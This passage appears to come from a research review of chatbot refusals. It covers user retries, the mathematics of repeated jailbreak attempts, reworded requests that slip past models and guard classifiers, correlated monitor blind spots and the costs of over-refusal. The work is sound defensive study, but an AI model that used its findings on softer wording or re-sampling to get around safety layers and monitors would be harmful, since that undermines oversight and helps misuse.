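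Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the motive hardly mattered. The best predictor of satisfaction was how well the reply matched the participant's expectations, with an effect size (η²) of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00 for the motive. The 0.73 is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants rated both the match and their satisfaction right after reading the same reply, and someone pleased with a reply will tend to rate both highly. The comparison of styles is stronger evidence, because the researchers decided who saw which style. Reply style explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the reply, and the motive explained almost none.

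Mistaken refusals seem to annoy people more than justified ones, as one would expect, although the researchers conclude from a further analysis in the paper that people with a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals than people with an innocent one. Their regression has separate terms for the response style, the motive, the combination of the two, and whether the chatbot had refused the "right" request. In this design the last term follows from the others, so none of them can be interpreted alone. Added together, they put satisfaction with a direct refusal about 0.7 points *lower* for people with an innocent motive. With partial compliance there was no difference.

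The requests were also mild. Participants asked how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are, and a chatbot that won't answer such questions looks broken, whatever the reason for the refusal. People may be more forgiving when they have asked for something obviously dangerous.

### Votes between two answers

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied real requests, including some dangerous ones. The data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send one prompt to two models and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or appropriateness, from technical ones, in which the model lacks the ability or information. The classifier labelled 88% of test replies correctly. Pasch then applied it to 49,938 comparisons in which the user had sent a single prompt.

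Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won 4% of the time against ordinary replies. Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21, after adjusting for the models involved and the length and relevance of the replies.

Voters favored ethical refusals slightly more often when the prompt was clearly risky. These refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. But 70% of ethical refusals were to prompts the classifier did not flag, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The higher win rate for flagged prompts fits the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but these are raw rates that don't account for whether the other model also refused. The other model is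 more likely to refuse a risky prompt, and a refusal is more likely to win against another refusal.

Ethical refusals also won more often when they were longer or more similar to the user's prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point higher win rate, and the same increase in similarity with a 1.6-point higher rate. Length made no clear difference for technical refusals. These are correlations, so the longer refusals may have won more often for other reasons, such as offering an alternative.

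Explanations may also stop helping when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared replies. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. With two refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. The reasons were about missing or conflicting information, so the result may not apply to safety refusals.

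Nahar and colleagues also found that people preferred a wrong answer to a refusal, even though they rated wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. Yet their overall opinion of the system was about the same whether or not it had refused anything. People can evidently dislike a refusal without giving up on the chatbot, so they might well ask again.

### Would gentler refusals mean fewer retries?

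All three studies measured perceptions or preferences, not retries. Zheng et al. and Nahar et al. used prepared replies, so participants could not reword a question and get a new answer. Pasch excluded longer conversations, partly because they might contain jailbreak attempts. A Chatbot Arena voter who gets one refusal often has no need to retry, because the other model has given a full answer.

The claim that gentler refusals would reduce retries is therefore an inference, and it could be wrong for several reasons. Of the 231 people in the UK survey who had tried to get around a refusal, 111 did not list wanting information among their reasons. People who are curious or bored can still treat a kinder refusal as a boundary to explore. For those who do want the information, an explanation may make the refusal easier to accept, but it may also reveal what to change in the request.

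Frustration can also make people give up. Direct refusals reduced people's willingness to use the chatbot again the most, so a gentler reply might keep some of them in the conversation, where they could ask again. The effect of partial compliance is especially hard to predict. Some people would be content with general information, while others would not realize the chatbot had held anything back and would ask for more detail.

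The closest behavioural evidence instead supports longer refusals, because users of GPT-3.5 Turbo in Kireyev's logs seemed keener to continue only when its refusals were short. But that evidence comes from one old model, and some of its users were unusually persistent. A company could test the idea properly by randomly varying the style of refusal and counting retries across all of a user's conversations, including those started in a new window.

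## How success grows with the number of attempts: the mathematics

The effect of retries on a filter depends on how many people retry and how often a retry works. Suppose every attempt at a request has the same chance *p* of getting an answer, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

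1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a success probability of p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%. For a small number of attempts k, the chance is close to k × p, but its growth slows as k increases. At the same odds, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400.

If 10,000 users make up to three attempts each, with an illustrative 1% chance of success per attempt, about 297 of them get through. The chance that anyone gets through matters more when a single answer could do great harm. With a million users, three attempts each and a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, there is a 95% chance of at least one success.

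Three attempts per user is a high estimate, though. In Kireyev's logs, only about one in nine refused conversations contained a visible retry. Suppose 10,000 users each ask once, and each attempt again has a 1% chance of success. About 100 get an answer. Of the 9,900 who are refused, 1,100 try once more, and 11 of them succeed. Retries then account for only a tenth of the leaks. To produce as many leaks as first attempts, retries would have to succeed about 9% of the time. Retries could still match first attempts, since rewording may help and the logs miss people who start again in a new chat, but this can't be assumed.

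### Why the average misleads

Requests differ in how hard they are to get answered. Suppose 90% of them have a 0.1% chance per attempt and the other 10% have a 10% chance. The average is 1.09%. If every request had exactly that chance, ten attempts would succeed for 10.4% of requests. In fact they succeed for about 7.4%:

0.9 × (1 − 0.999^10) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^10) ≈ 0.009 + 0.065 = 0.074

After 100 attempts the gap is much wider, 18.6% against 66.6%. The easy requests tend to succeed early, so those still failing are mostly hard. Among requests that have failed ten times, the average chance of success on the next attempt falls to about 0.47%.

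This always happens when the odds vary. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a study of how reliably AI agents complete tasks, includes a proof for repeated trials that share a hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task. The chance of at least one success is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average odds, and it is strictly lower for two or more trials unless the odds are the same under every condition. This is because (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k trials fail, is a convex function of p (its graph bends upwards), so its average across conditions is at least as high as its value at the average p.

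If ten strangers each make one attempt at a separate request, drawn at random from the same mixture, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 10.4%. That figure is misleading for one person who keeps repeating the same request, because if the request is hard, it is hard on every attempt, whereas the strangers' requests are drawn separately and are unlikely to all be equally hard.

### From mixtures to power laws

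Real requests don't fall into two neat groups. A common way to model a smooth spread of odds is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). A small α piles up requests near zero, which here means requests that almost never get an answer. The average share still failing after k attempts is

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)]

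where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When k is large, this is roughly a constant times k^(−α). The table compares requests that all have a 1% chance with a Beta distribution that has the same average (α = 0.5, β = 49.5).

| Attempts | Still failing, all requests at 1% | Still failing, Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 57.4% |
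| 1,000 | 0.004% | 21.7% |

With equal odds, every 69 further attempts halve the number of failures. With this Beta distribution, the total number of attempts eventually has to quadruple to halve them. The difference is barely noticeable to someone who stops after a few tries, but it is very large for an automated attack.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this kind of mixture to explain why earlier experiments did not match the simple formula. Those experiments had found that when models get many attempts at a set of problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law, a × k^(−b), much more slowly than the exponential fall the formula predicts. (Once failures are few, this quantity is almost the same as the share still failing.) Schaeffer and colleagues looked at 128 mathematics problems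 and at 159 harmful prompts that an automated attack had tried up to 10,000 times each. The fall was exponential for each individual problem or prompt, and the power law appeared only in the average.

They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, close to p = 0, the number of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies this concentration of very hard problems (those with p near 0). For text attacks on six commercial models of the time, the fitted exponents ran from 0.26 to 0.49, which means that halving the remaining shortfall takes between about 4 and 15 times as many attempts. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was the exception. The attack eventually succeeded on every prompt, so no very hard prompts slowed the average down, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

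For a finite set of requests, the average failure rate is a sum of exponentials, one for each request. After enough attempts, only the slowest-decaying exponential, that of the hardest request, still matters. In the two-group example, this happens after about 100 attempts, when nearly all the remaining failures come from the group at 0.1% and the curve is a plain exponential.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that this explains why some published curves seem to switch from a power law to an exponential. Biroli tested small open models on up to 400 harmful prompts, with up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each. The switch came earlier in smaller random subsets of the prompts, as expected if the hardest prompt in each subset causes it.

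Biroli also doubts that there was a true power law before the switch, because the exponent drifted from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after hundreds of attempts without settling. A model in which difficulty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale fitted better. Biroli fitted this model to one run, with 100 altered versions of each prompt and 300 replies to each version, and used it to predict a separate run with 10,000 versions and one reply to each. The model's forecasts of the share still failing were off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from a Beta distribution were off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. The Beta distribution is therefore a convenient approximation, and forecasts far beyond the tested number of attempts depend heavily on the assumed distribution of difficulty.

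The judge that decides what counts as a success is another weak point. One automated judge in Biroli's study flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, while another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. When people checked a sample from one model without seeing the labels, they found only 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge harmful. False flags accumulate over repeated attempts just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless replies, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out. With f = 1%, 100 attempts per request would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on 63% of requests. A success rate means little without the number of attempts. Even with a perfect judge, counting a request as broken after a single success lets anyone raise an attack's success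 rate just by sampling more, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns.

### New wordings and repeated draws

Rephrasing a request can be much more likely to succeed than resending it, even when the average chance per attempt is the same. Suppose one wording in 100 always works and the rest never do. A user who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while a user who tries 100 randomly chosen wordings once each has a 63% chance. If every wording instead works 1% of the time, both approaches have a 63% chance.

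Biroli combines the two cases in one formula. With N wordings, each sent M times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − [average of (1 − p_w)^M]^N

where p_w is the chance that wording *w* works on a single try and the average runs over all possible wordings. Extra draws (M) help only as far as the outcome depends on luck. Extra wordings (N) help in both cases, provided that they really are separate picks.

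One person's rewordings usually aren't independent. Adding "please" and then "it's for a project" keeps the request close to its original wording, so if one version fails, the next probably will too. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training models to give more varied answers, describes a rule of thumb that if the results of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, k attempts are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, ten attempts are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than about 3.3.

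The rule is crude, but it correctly shows that correlation between attempts lowers the chance of success. In the two-group example, ρ is about 0.08, so ten attempts count as 5.8 independent ones. This gives a 6.1% chance of at least one success, compared with the true figure of 7.4%.

Ten thousand people probably vary their wording more than one person does, even though people who react to the same refusal may well converge on the same excuse. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied which words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas of computer use. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. The study looked at single terms, not whole requests.

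Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report software security flaws, are a closer parallel. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed 35 of these programmes and found that an individual's finds in any one programme drop off quickly. The frequency of a k-th find fell as k^(−1.85), so a tenth find was about 1.4% as frequent as a first. But the total number of bugs grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, with an exponent of 1.10, so twice as many researchers corresponded to about 2.1 times as many bugs. They suggest that each newcomer brings a different mix of skills and ways of thinking.

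This may be partly because large, popular companies attract more researchers and have more software to break. Bounty hunters are also skilled, and they have a reason to avoid each other's ideas, since only the first person to report a bug gets paid. Chatbot users have no such incentive. When thousands of them paste in the same viral prompt, they increase M but not N.

A large and varied crowd also turns up rare wordings that a small test would miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had a model write 100,000 different queries about each of 19 dangerous substances and measured how likely each query was to produce harmful information. If query *i* succeeds with probability p_i, the chance that at least one of them works is

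1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

This risk often comes largely from a few queries with unusually high odds, and the highest odds in a sample rise predictably as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues estimated the highest odds among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. In most tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which is quicker than judging full replies but less realistic. The forecasts also depend on later queries resembling the tested ones. Ordinary users' rewordings may not, since the model that wrote the test queries was told to extract the information.

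### Isolated, persistent and sharing users

Three cases show what sharing adds. All of them start from a 1% chance per attempt.

With three attempts each, about 297 of 10,000 isolated users get through. If another 10,000 come next week and the filter hasn't changed, about 297 more get through, so the total rises but the share of users who succeed stays at about 3%. If everyone made all three attempts regardless of the results, there would be 300 successes on average, however strongly the attempts were correlated. Correlation only affects whether those successes are spread across many users or concentrated among fewer.

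A persistent attacker who makes 300 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For a hard request, with a 0.1% chance per attempt, that falls to 26%. An attacker who studies each refusal can improve the odds from one attempt to the next, and then the formula underestimates the danger. But if the attacker tells nobody, only one person gets through.

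**Suppose 10,000 users share their successes.** Each person who gets through passes the wording to *m* others who would not have succeeded by themselves, and it works for a share *r* of them. Each success then leads to m × r more. If m × r is below 1, the sharing eventually stops, and each original discovery produces 1 / (1 − m × r) successes in all. With one recipient each and r = 50%, the 297 original discoveries lead to 594 successes in total. With three recipients each, m × r is 1.5, and each round produces more successes than the last. After ten rounds, a single discovery would account for about 170 successes, and the number would keep growing until there were no new recipients or the company blocked the wording.

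The same arithmetic describes the spread of an epidemic, and it quantifies the difference between scattered leaks and a search in which successful wordings are kept. One attacker who publishes a reliable wording may do more damage to a filter than all 297 isolated users together.

Retention can also fail in this model. Clara, who got the name of the murderer by sending the same question twice, has no wording to pass on. She can only advise people to try again, and at r = 1% each success would need more than 100 listeners to keep the chain going. A popular prompt that rarely works, like the viral Midjourney prompt in the WildChat logs, has the same problem. And if a company blocks a wording quickly, *m* includes only the people who used it before the block. How often users pass wordings on can't be worked out from these numbers and would have to be measured.

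Sharing makes little difference to how soon a crowd finds its first gap. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, studied searchers who look for a treasure hidden in one of many boxes. A large group that never communicates needs, on average, at most about four times as long as a perfectly coordinated one, unless the search is very short. *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (2015) had already reported the same factor of four for an earlier version of the problem. Ordinary users would do worse, because these searchers follow a carefully designed random strategy and know which boxes are more likely to hold the treasure. The model also ends when somebody finds the treasure, whereas most of the trouble from a filter gap comes after its discovery, when other people learn about it.

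### From a gap to harm

Most filter gaps do little damage. If a chatbot breaks a rule against revealing the end of a detective novel, it spoils the book for a reader. Even on dangerous subjects, one answer is often only a small part of what someone would need to cause harm.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built a model that connects the two. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one concerns a hypothetical AI company whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. An "attempt" here means something much bigger than a message: a person spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The expected damage per year is

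a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage if one succeeds, p(t) is the chance of success after *t* days of work, and f(t) describes how many people are willing to spend that long. The company calculates this with and without its AI model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

In this model, safeguards work by slowing people down. Suppose a project needs 60 answers and a person can use two a day, so it takes 30 days. If getting each answer past the filter takes another day, the project takes 90 days, and many people will have given up by then. The company estimates the delay by paying a team of testers to get around the safeguards and recording how long they need. A gap that works once for one question saves one day. A "universal jailbreak", which works for nearly any question and takes no skill to use, removes almost all of the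 delay for everyone who hears of it.

Clymer and colleagues recognise that people who find and share a universal jailbreak may not intend harm themselves. To see how fast the risk would then grow, they simulated attempts throughout a year and made a universal jailbreak public partway through. The risk did not jump immediately, because people who had just gained full access still had weeks of work ahead of them. With the example settings, it took three months to exceed the hypothetical company's limit. The company allows itself one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access, so it would have acted in time.

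Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, so the three months is not a reliable forecast. The simulation assumes that the news inspires no additional attempts and that time is the only obstacle. The qualitative result is more useful. If harm takes months of work, a company can tolerate some gaps, provided that it notices and closes them before many people have used them for long.

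This argument fails for harms that need only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues accept that a one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave that problem open. In such cases, the chance of damage is much closer to the chance that at least one person gets through. With enough people trying, that chance can approach certainty even when each attempt almost always fails.

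## Laboratory tests of repeated and reworded requests

In a laboratory, researchers can send a model the same prohibited request a hundred times, or in three different wordings, and count how often it answers. This gives the success rate of a retry, which the chat logs lack, but only for requests the researchers chose.

### The same words again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model replied 20 times to each of 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, five times at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A request "flips" if its replies don't all get the same label. At a temperature of zero, 4.9% to 12.0% of requests flipped within five replies, depending on the model. At a temperature of one, 12.6% to 23.6% did.

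Replies can differ between runs even at temperature zero, where no random draw takes place, because a server processes many requests together and the mix affects how it rounds its sums. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and so change the rest of the reply. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12–58% of replies at this setting repeated exactly from one run to the next, although the verdict on them changed in only 1.0–4.3% of cases. Turning off sampling therefore removes most, but not all, of the chance variation from a test like Anonto and colleagues' comparison of paraphrases.

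Some of the flips are labeling errors by the judge. At a temperature of zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 of the requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of these sets. So at least 9 of that model's 81 flips were judge errors. If the judge erred at the same rate on the other requests, its errors would account for about 51 of the 81. For Llama 3.1, the same check found one error in 643 sets, so most of that model's flips are probably real.

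Many requests switched only between a refusal and a partial answer, so a flip isn't necessarily a gap either. Across all 20 replies, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. Of the 3,504 pairings of a request with a model, only 454 (13%) produced full compliance at least once. Among those, the median expected number of attempts needed was two. This resembles the mixture of easy and hard requests in the mathematics of repeated attempts, in that a few succeed almost immediately and most don't succeed in 20 tries.

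The subject of the request matters too. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Re-rolling seems to work best where the rule is unclear.

A higher temperature makes replies more varied without making the average reply more compliant. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at a temperature of one. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that temperature made little difference to the failure rates of three models, including GPT-4o, and that a fourth model failed less often as the temperature rose. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, researchers sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models, 49 times at each of 49 settings. The success rate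 of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. The extra randomness had lowered the odds for many requests while raising others from practically zero to a small chance, so it mainly helps people who repeat a request.

### Deciding what counts as an answer

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a longer test of re-rolling. The researchers sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. They set the temperature to 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. When they sent each request once, none of their three automatic checks found a success. They then sent each request 100 times.

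| Test of success | Requests with at least one success in 100 replies |
|---|---|
| The reply contains no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences rates the reply as risky | 80% |
| A language model finds no refusal and rates the reply as specific and convincing | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Some replies without a refusal phrase were incoherent text that only repeated words from the request. A gap requires an answer, so counting every reply without a refusal phrase would have more than doubled the number of gaps found by the manual review. The review's 42% figure is a rough guide because it rests on one reviewer's subjective criteria. However, it closely matched the result of the strictest automatic check, and both suggest that re-rolling alone eventually worked for a large minority of the requests.

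The 42% figure counts requests that succeeded at any point within 100 attempts. If all 50 requests had the same odds, each attempt would have about a 0.5% chance of success, and someone who gave up after three would succeed less than 2% of the time. The odds presumably vary between requests, as they did in Larsen's test.

The definition of failure can also change how models compare. Broadwater collected 100 replies to each of 90 prompts at a temperature of zero from two small open models, Google's Gemma 3n and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Counting only harmful replies, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and gpt-oss 1.3%. When Broadwater also counted replies that didn't explicitly refuse, even if they avoided harmful instructions, the rates were 19.5% and 1.7%. Adding incoherent replies raised the gpt-oss rate to 7.8%. Gemma's failure rate was therefore about four, eleven or two and a half times that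 of gpt-oss under the three definitions.

A test can give misleading results if its requests were never prohibited, even if every reply is judged correctly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, which includes one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests on political activities, answering only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the others may be correctly following its rules, and someone who gets such an answer on a second try is in the same position as Ben, who had finished the detective novel.

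### Softer wording

Rewording a request changed the outcome far more than repeating it did in Larsen's tests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model rewrite each one in two other styles, so that every request had a blunt, a direct and an indirect version. The blunt version states the harmful aim outright, the direct version states it in neutral language, and the indirect version only implies it.

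The comparison depends on all three versions asking for the same thing. Two language models checked this for every request, and two people checked 100 sets. One person judged the intent unchanged in 97% of the sets and the other in 100%, and they usually picked the indirect version as the least explicit. They had more trouble telling the direct version from the blunt one, so the contrast between the indirect version and the other two is better supported.

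Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and counted it as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. A second model, Qwen3 32B, answered more of each kind (482, 114 and 27), but its counts fell in the same order.

In Karne's test, softer wording usually got the model to provide what it had refused to give when asked bluntly. Karne graded the replies as answers to the original request, to check whether the softer versions were simply milder requests that the model was right to answer. Gemma refused 344 requests in the blunt version but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both found at least one harmful reply. Human reviewers judged more strictly, rating nearly all of a sample of 200 answers as harmful. In Jordan's experiment, by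 contrast, users would have had to settle for an explanation of a topic.

### When the model and the guard miss the same thing

A second layer is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. Karne gave the same requests to four guard models that read only the request, each set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary WildChat messages. The table shows how many of the 647 requests each guard flagged in each wording. Softer wording had gotten 344 of the requests past the first layer, and the last column shows how many of those also got past the guard.

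| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

Every guard flagged the blunt versions most often, although Gemma refused nearly all of those anyway. The guards were weakest on the indirect versions, which Gemma was least likely to refuse.

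Guard verdicts also vary by chance. The best of the four guards, gpt-oss-safeguard, generates written reasoning before its verdict. At this threshold, which was extremely close to the top of its scale, 17–25% of its verdicts changed between runs. Karne used the majority verdict from three runs, but a user who resends the same request might get past this kind of guard by luck.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for what such shared weaknesses cost. If one layer misses a share p₁ of requests and another misses a share p₂, the share that gets past both is

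p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the layers fail independently, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. A positive correlation increases the share that gets through, though the second layer still helps as long as it stops something that the first one lets past.

Karne's figures show how large this effect can be. Gemma answered 423 of the 1,941 versions across all three wordings (22%), and Qwen3Guard missed about 24%. If these failures were independent, about 5% of the versions would have got past both. About 14% did, a correlation of roughly 0.5. The guard flagged three-quarters of all the versions but only about a third of those Gemma answered.

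That calculation gives the three wordings equal weight, but they wouldn't be equally common in real traffic. The difference is smaller among the indirect versions alone, where Qwen3Guard flagged 40% overall and 26% of those that Gemma answered. Most of the correlation therefore comes from the wording, which affects both the model and the guard. Someone who softens a refused request makes the model more likely to answer and the guard more likely to miss it, whether or not they know that a guard exists.

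Severity could produce a similar pattern if Gemma answered milder requests and the guards didn't flag them because they were mild. Karne therefore compared requests within each of eight categories of harm. The four guards combined caught refused requests more often than answered ones in every category, so differences between categories don't explain the result. Requests within a category could still differ in severity.

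Karne also looked for a cause in Qwen3Guard's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Karne calculated the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added it while the guard processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%, even though the text was unchanged. A random change of the same size had almost no effect, while a difference calculated from *harmless* blunt and indirect requests raised the share to 96%. Bluntness itself evidently makes the guard more likely to flag a request, although Karne tested only one kind of intervention on one guard.

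### Can more layers or better training help?

Adding a second guard had limited benefit. The best pair reduced the number of missed requests from 153 to 108, but it flagged 1.8% of ordinary messages. Loosening the threshold of gpt-oss-safeguard alone to the same 1.8% would have reduced its misses to 116. When Karne limited each pair to flagging 1% of ordinary messages and counted a request as flagged if either guard flagged it, no pair beat the best single guard. Averaging the two guards' scores beat it for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133 requests.

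This comparison also included three monitors that read Gemma's internal numbers instead of the text. Used alone, each missed between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests, so access to the model's internals did not remove the blind spot.

The monitors' misses overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, by at most 23 requests for any pair. This is limited reassurance, because softer wording had already got all 344 requests past the model, and each monitor missed so many of them that the overlap would have been large even if their failures were independent.

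A company could instead make its guard stricter. WildGuard missed only 39 of the 344 at a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary messages. But in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three open models refused 2.3–4.3% of 100,000 WildChat messages. A guard that blocked 10% of ordinary messages would therefore refuse more than twice as many as any of these models, and most of the extra refusals would be mistaken.

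Training worked better. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests in all three wordings and tested it on the other 197. The retrained guard caught 98% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. However, it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because all the indirect requests in its retraining data were labelled unsafe. When Karne added harmless requests in all three wordings to that data, the guard still caught 89% of the harmful ones and flagged only 1.1% of the harmless ones.

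However, the retrained guard also flagged more harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. The share flagged rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Adding a standard collection of harmless but suspicious-looking requests to the training data barely reduced this and cancelled the guard's gains on outside tests. Companies that want to learn from their users' rewordings would face the same problem, because they need both harmful and harmless examples of each style and can't reliably tell from a log which requests are harmful.

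### From written tests to ordinary users

These experiments show where gaps are likely to be, but not how often people come across them. To estimate that, a company would also need to know how many users ask for something prohibited and how they word it. Test sets are a poor guide to how users word their requests. Only 14 of Karne's 647 original requests were indirect, and Gemma answered 60 of the 647 in at least one of eight attempts. If the public asks less bluntly than test writers do, standard tests overstate how well a filter works.

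The experiment may also overstate a person's chance of getting an answer. A version of a request counted as answered if one reply in eight complied, so a person who sends it once has a lower chance of success. Karne also tested Gemma without the extra layers that surround a commercial chatbot. In particular, the guards did not check the replies. A reply may state plainly what the request only implied, so a guard that checked replies might catch some of what these guards missed.

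The link to retries is weaker still. Someone who words a prohibited request indirectly from the start may get an answer without ever being refused, and research on retries would miss that gap in the filter. Karne's results matter for retries only if people who are refused tend to try more indirect wording.

Users may not arrive at the indirect version, especially if they simplify a refused request as users of the recommendation bots did. The typical indirect version was 46 tokens long, compared with 32 for the blunt version and 20 for the direct one. Shortening a blunt request is therefore likely to bring it closer to the direct version, which Gemma answered about a fifth as often as the indirect one. Adding the polite context that Tian Pan describes would be more productive.

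## Simulated users who keep asking

Karne and Larsen sent each request by itself, so the model never saw that it had already refused the same thing. In an ordinary chat, people often retry in the same conversation, and the model reads the earlier refusal along with the new message before it replies. The refusal could make the retry look suspicious, or the new message could clear up a misunderstanding.

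### Explaining a harmless purpose

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated users who ask for something that looks harmful, have a harmless reason and carry on after an unhelpful reply. (Zheng also led the experiment on styles of refusal.) They took 398 requests from a public test set. An earlier project had written a safe and an unsafe context for each request and asked 21 people to judge each combination. Zheng and colleagues used the safe context as the user's real purpose. For example, a user who asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media is taking a marketing course. The user's first message contains the request but not the purpose.

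The simulated user can then make seven kinds of move. In three, the user reveals the purpose by explaining it, asking again with the purpose built into the question, or asking a related question that serves it. The related question is not really a retry, because the request has changed. In two others, the user adds nothing new and either objects to the reply or asks for the same thing in different words. In the remaining two, the user just says something like "hmm" or "okay".

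The researchers fixed the order of the moves in advance, and a language model wrote each message to suit the conversation so far. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, each went through 5,970 conversations with two to six user messages. In two-thirds of these conversations, at least one message revealed the purpose.

To measure how much the models helped, the researchers made a checklist for each request, with an average of 18 items of information that would serve the harmless purpose. They removed items that could also help someone do harm. The table shows how much of the checklist the models covered.

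| What the user sent | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request (one reply) | 10.5% | 24% | 37.6% |
| The request and its purpose together (one reply) | 25.2% | 53% | 72.1% |
| The request, then messages that never reveal the purpose (all replies) | 15.3% | 35% | 49.6% |
| The request, then messages that reveal it at least once (all replies) | 37.0% | 60% | 75.2% |

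The models could provide more information than they first did, and they provided much of it once the user explained the purpose. For 13 of the 14 models, a conversation with a clarification covered more of the checklist than a single reply to a request that stated its purpose at the start. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accumulated context can work better than explaining everything upfront. But the conversation totals combine up to six replies. Individually, the later replies in these conversations covered about 32% of the checklist, compared with 53% for the single reply to a request with its purpose. The later replies also became repetitive, and by the sixth, 77% of the items a reply covered had already come up.

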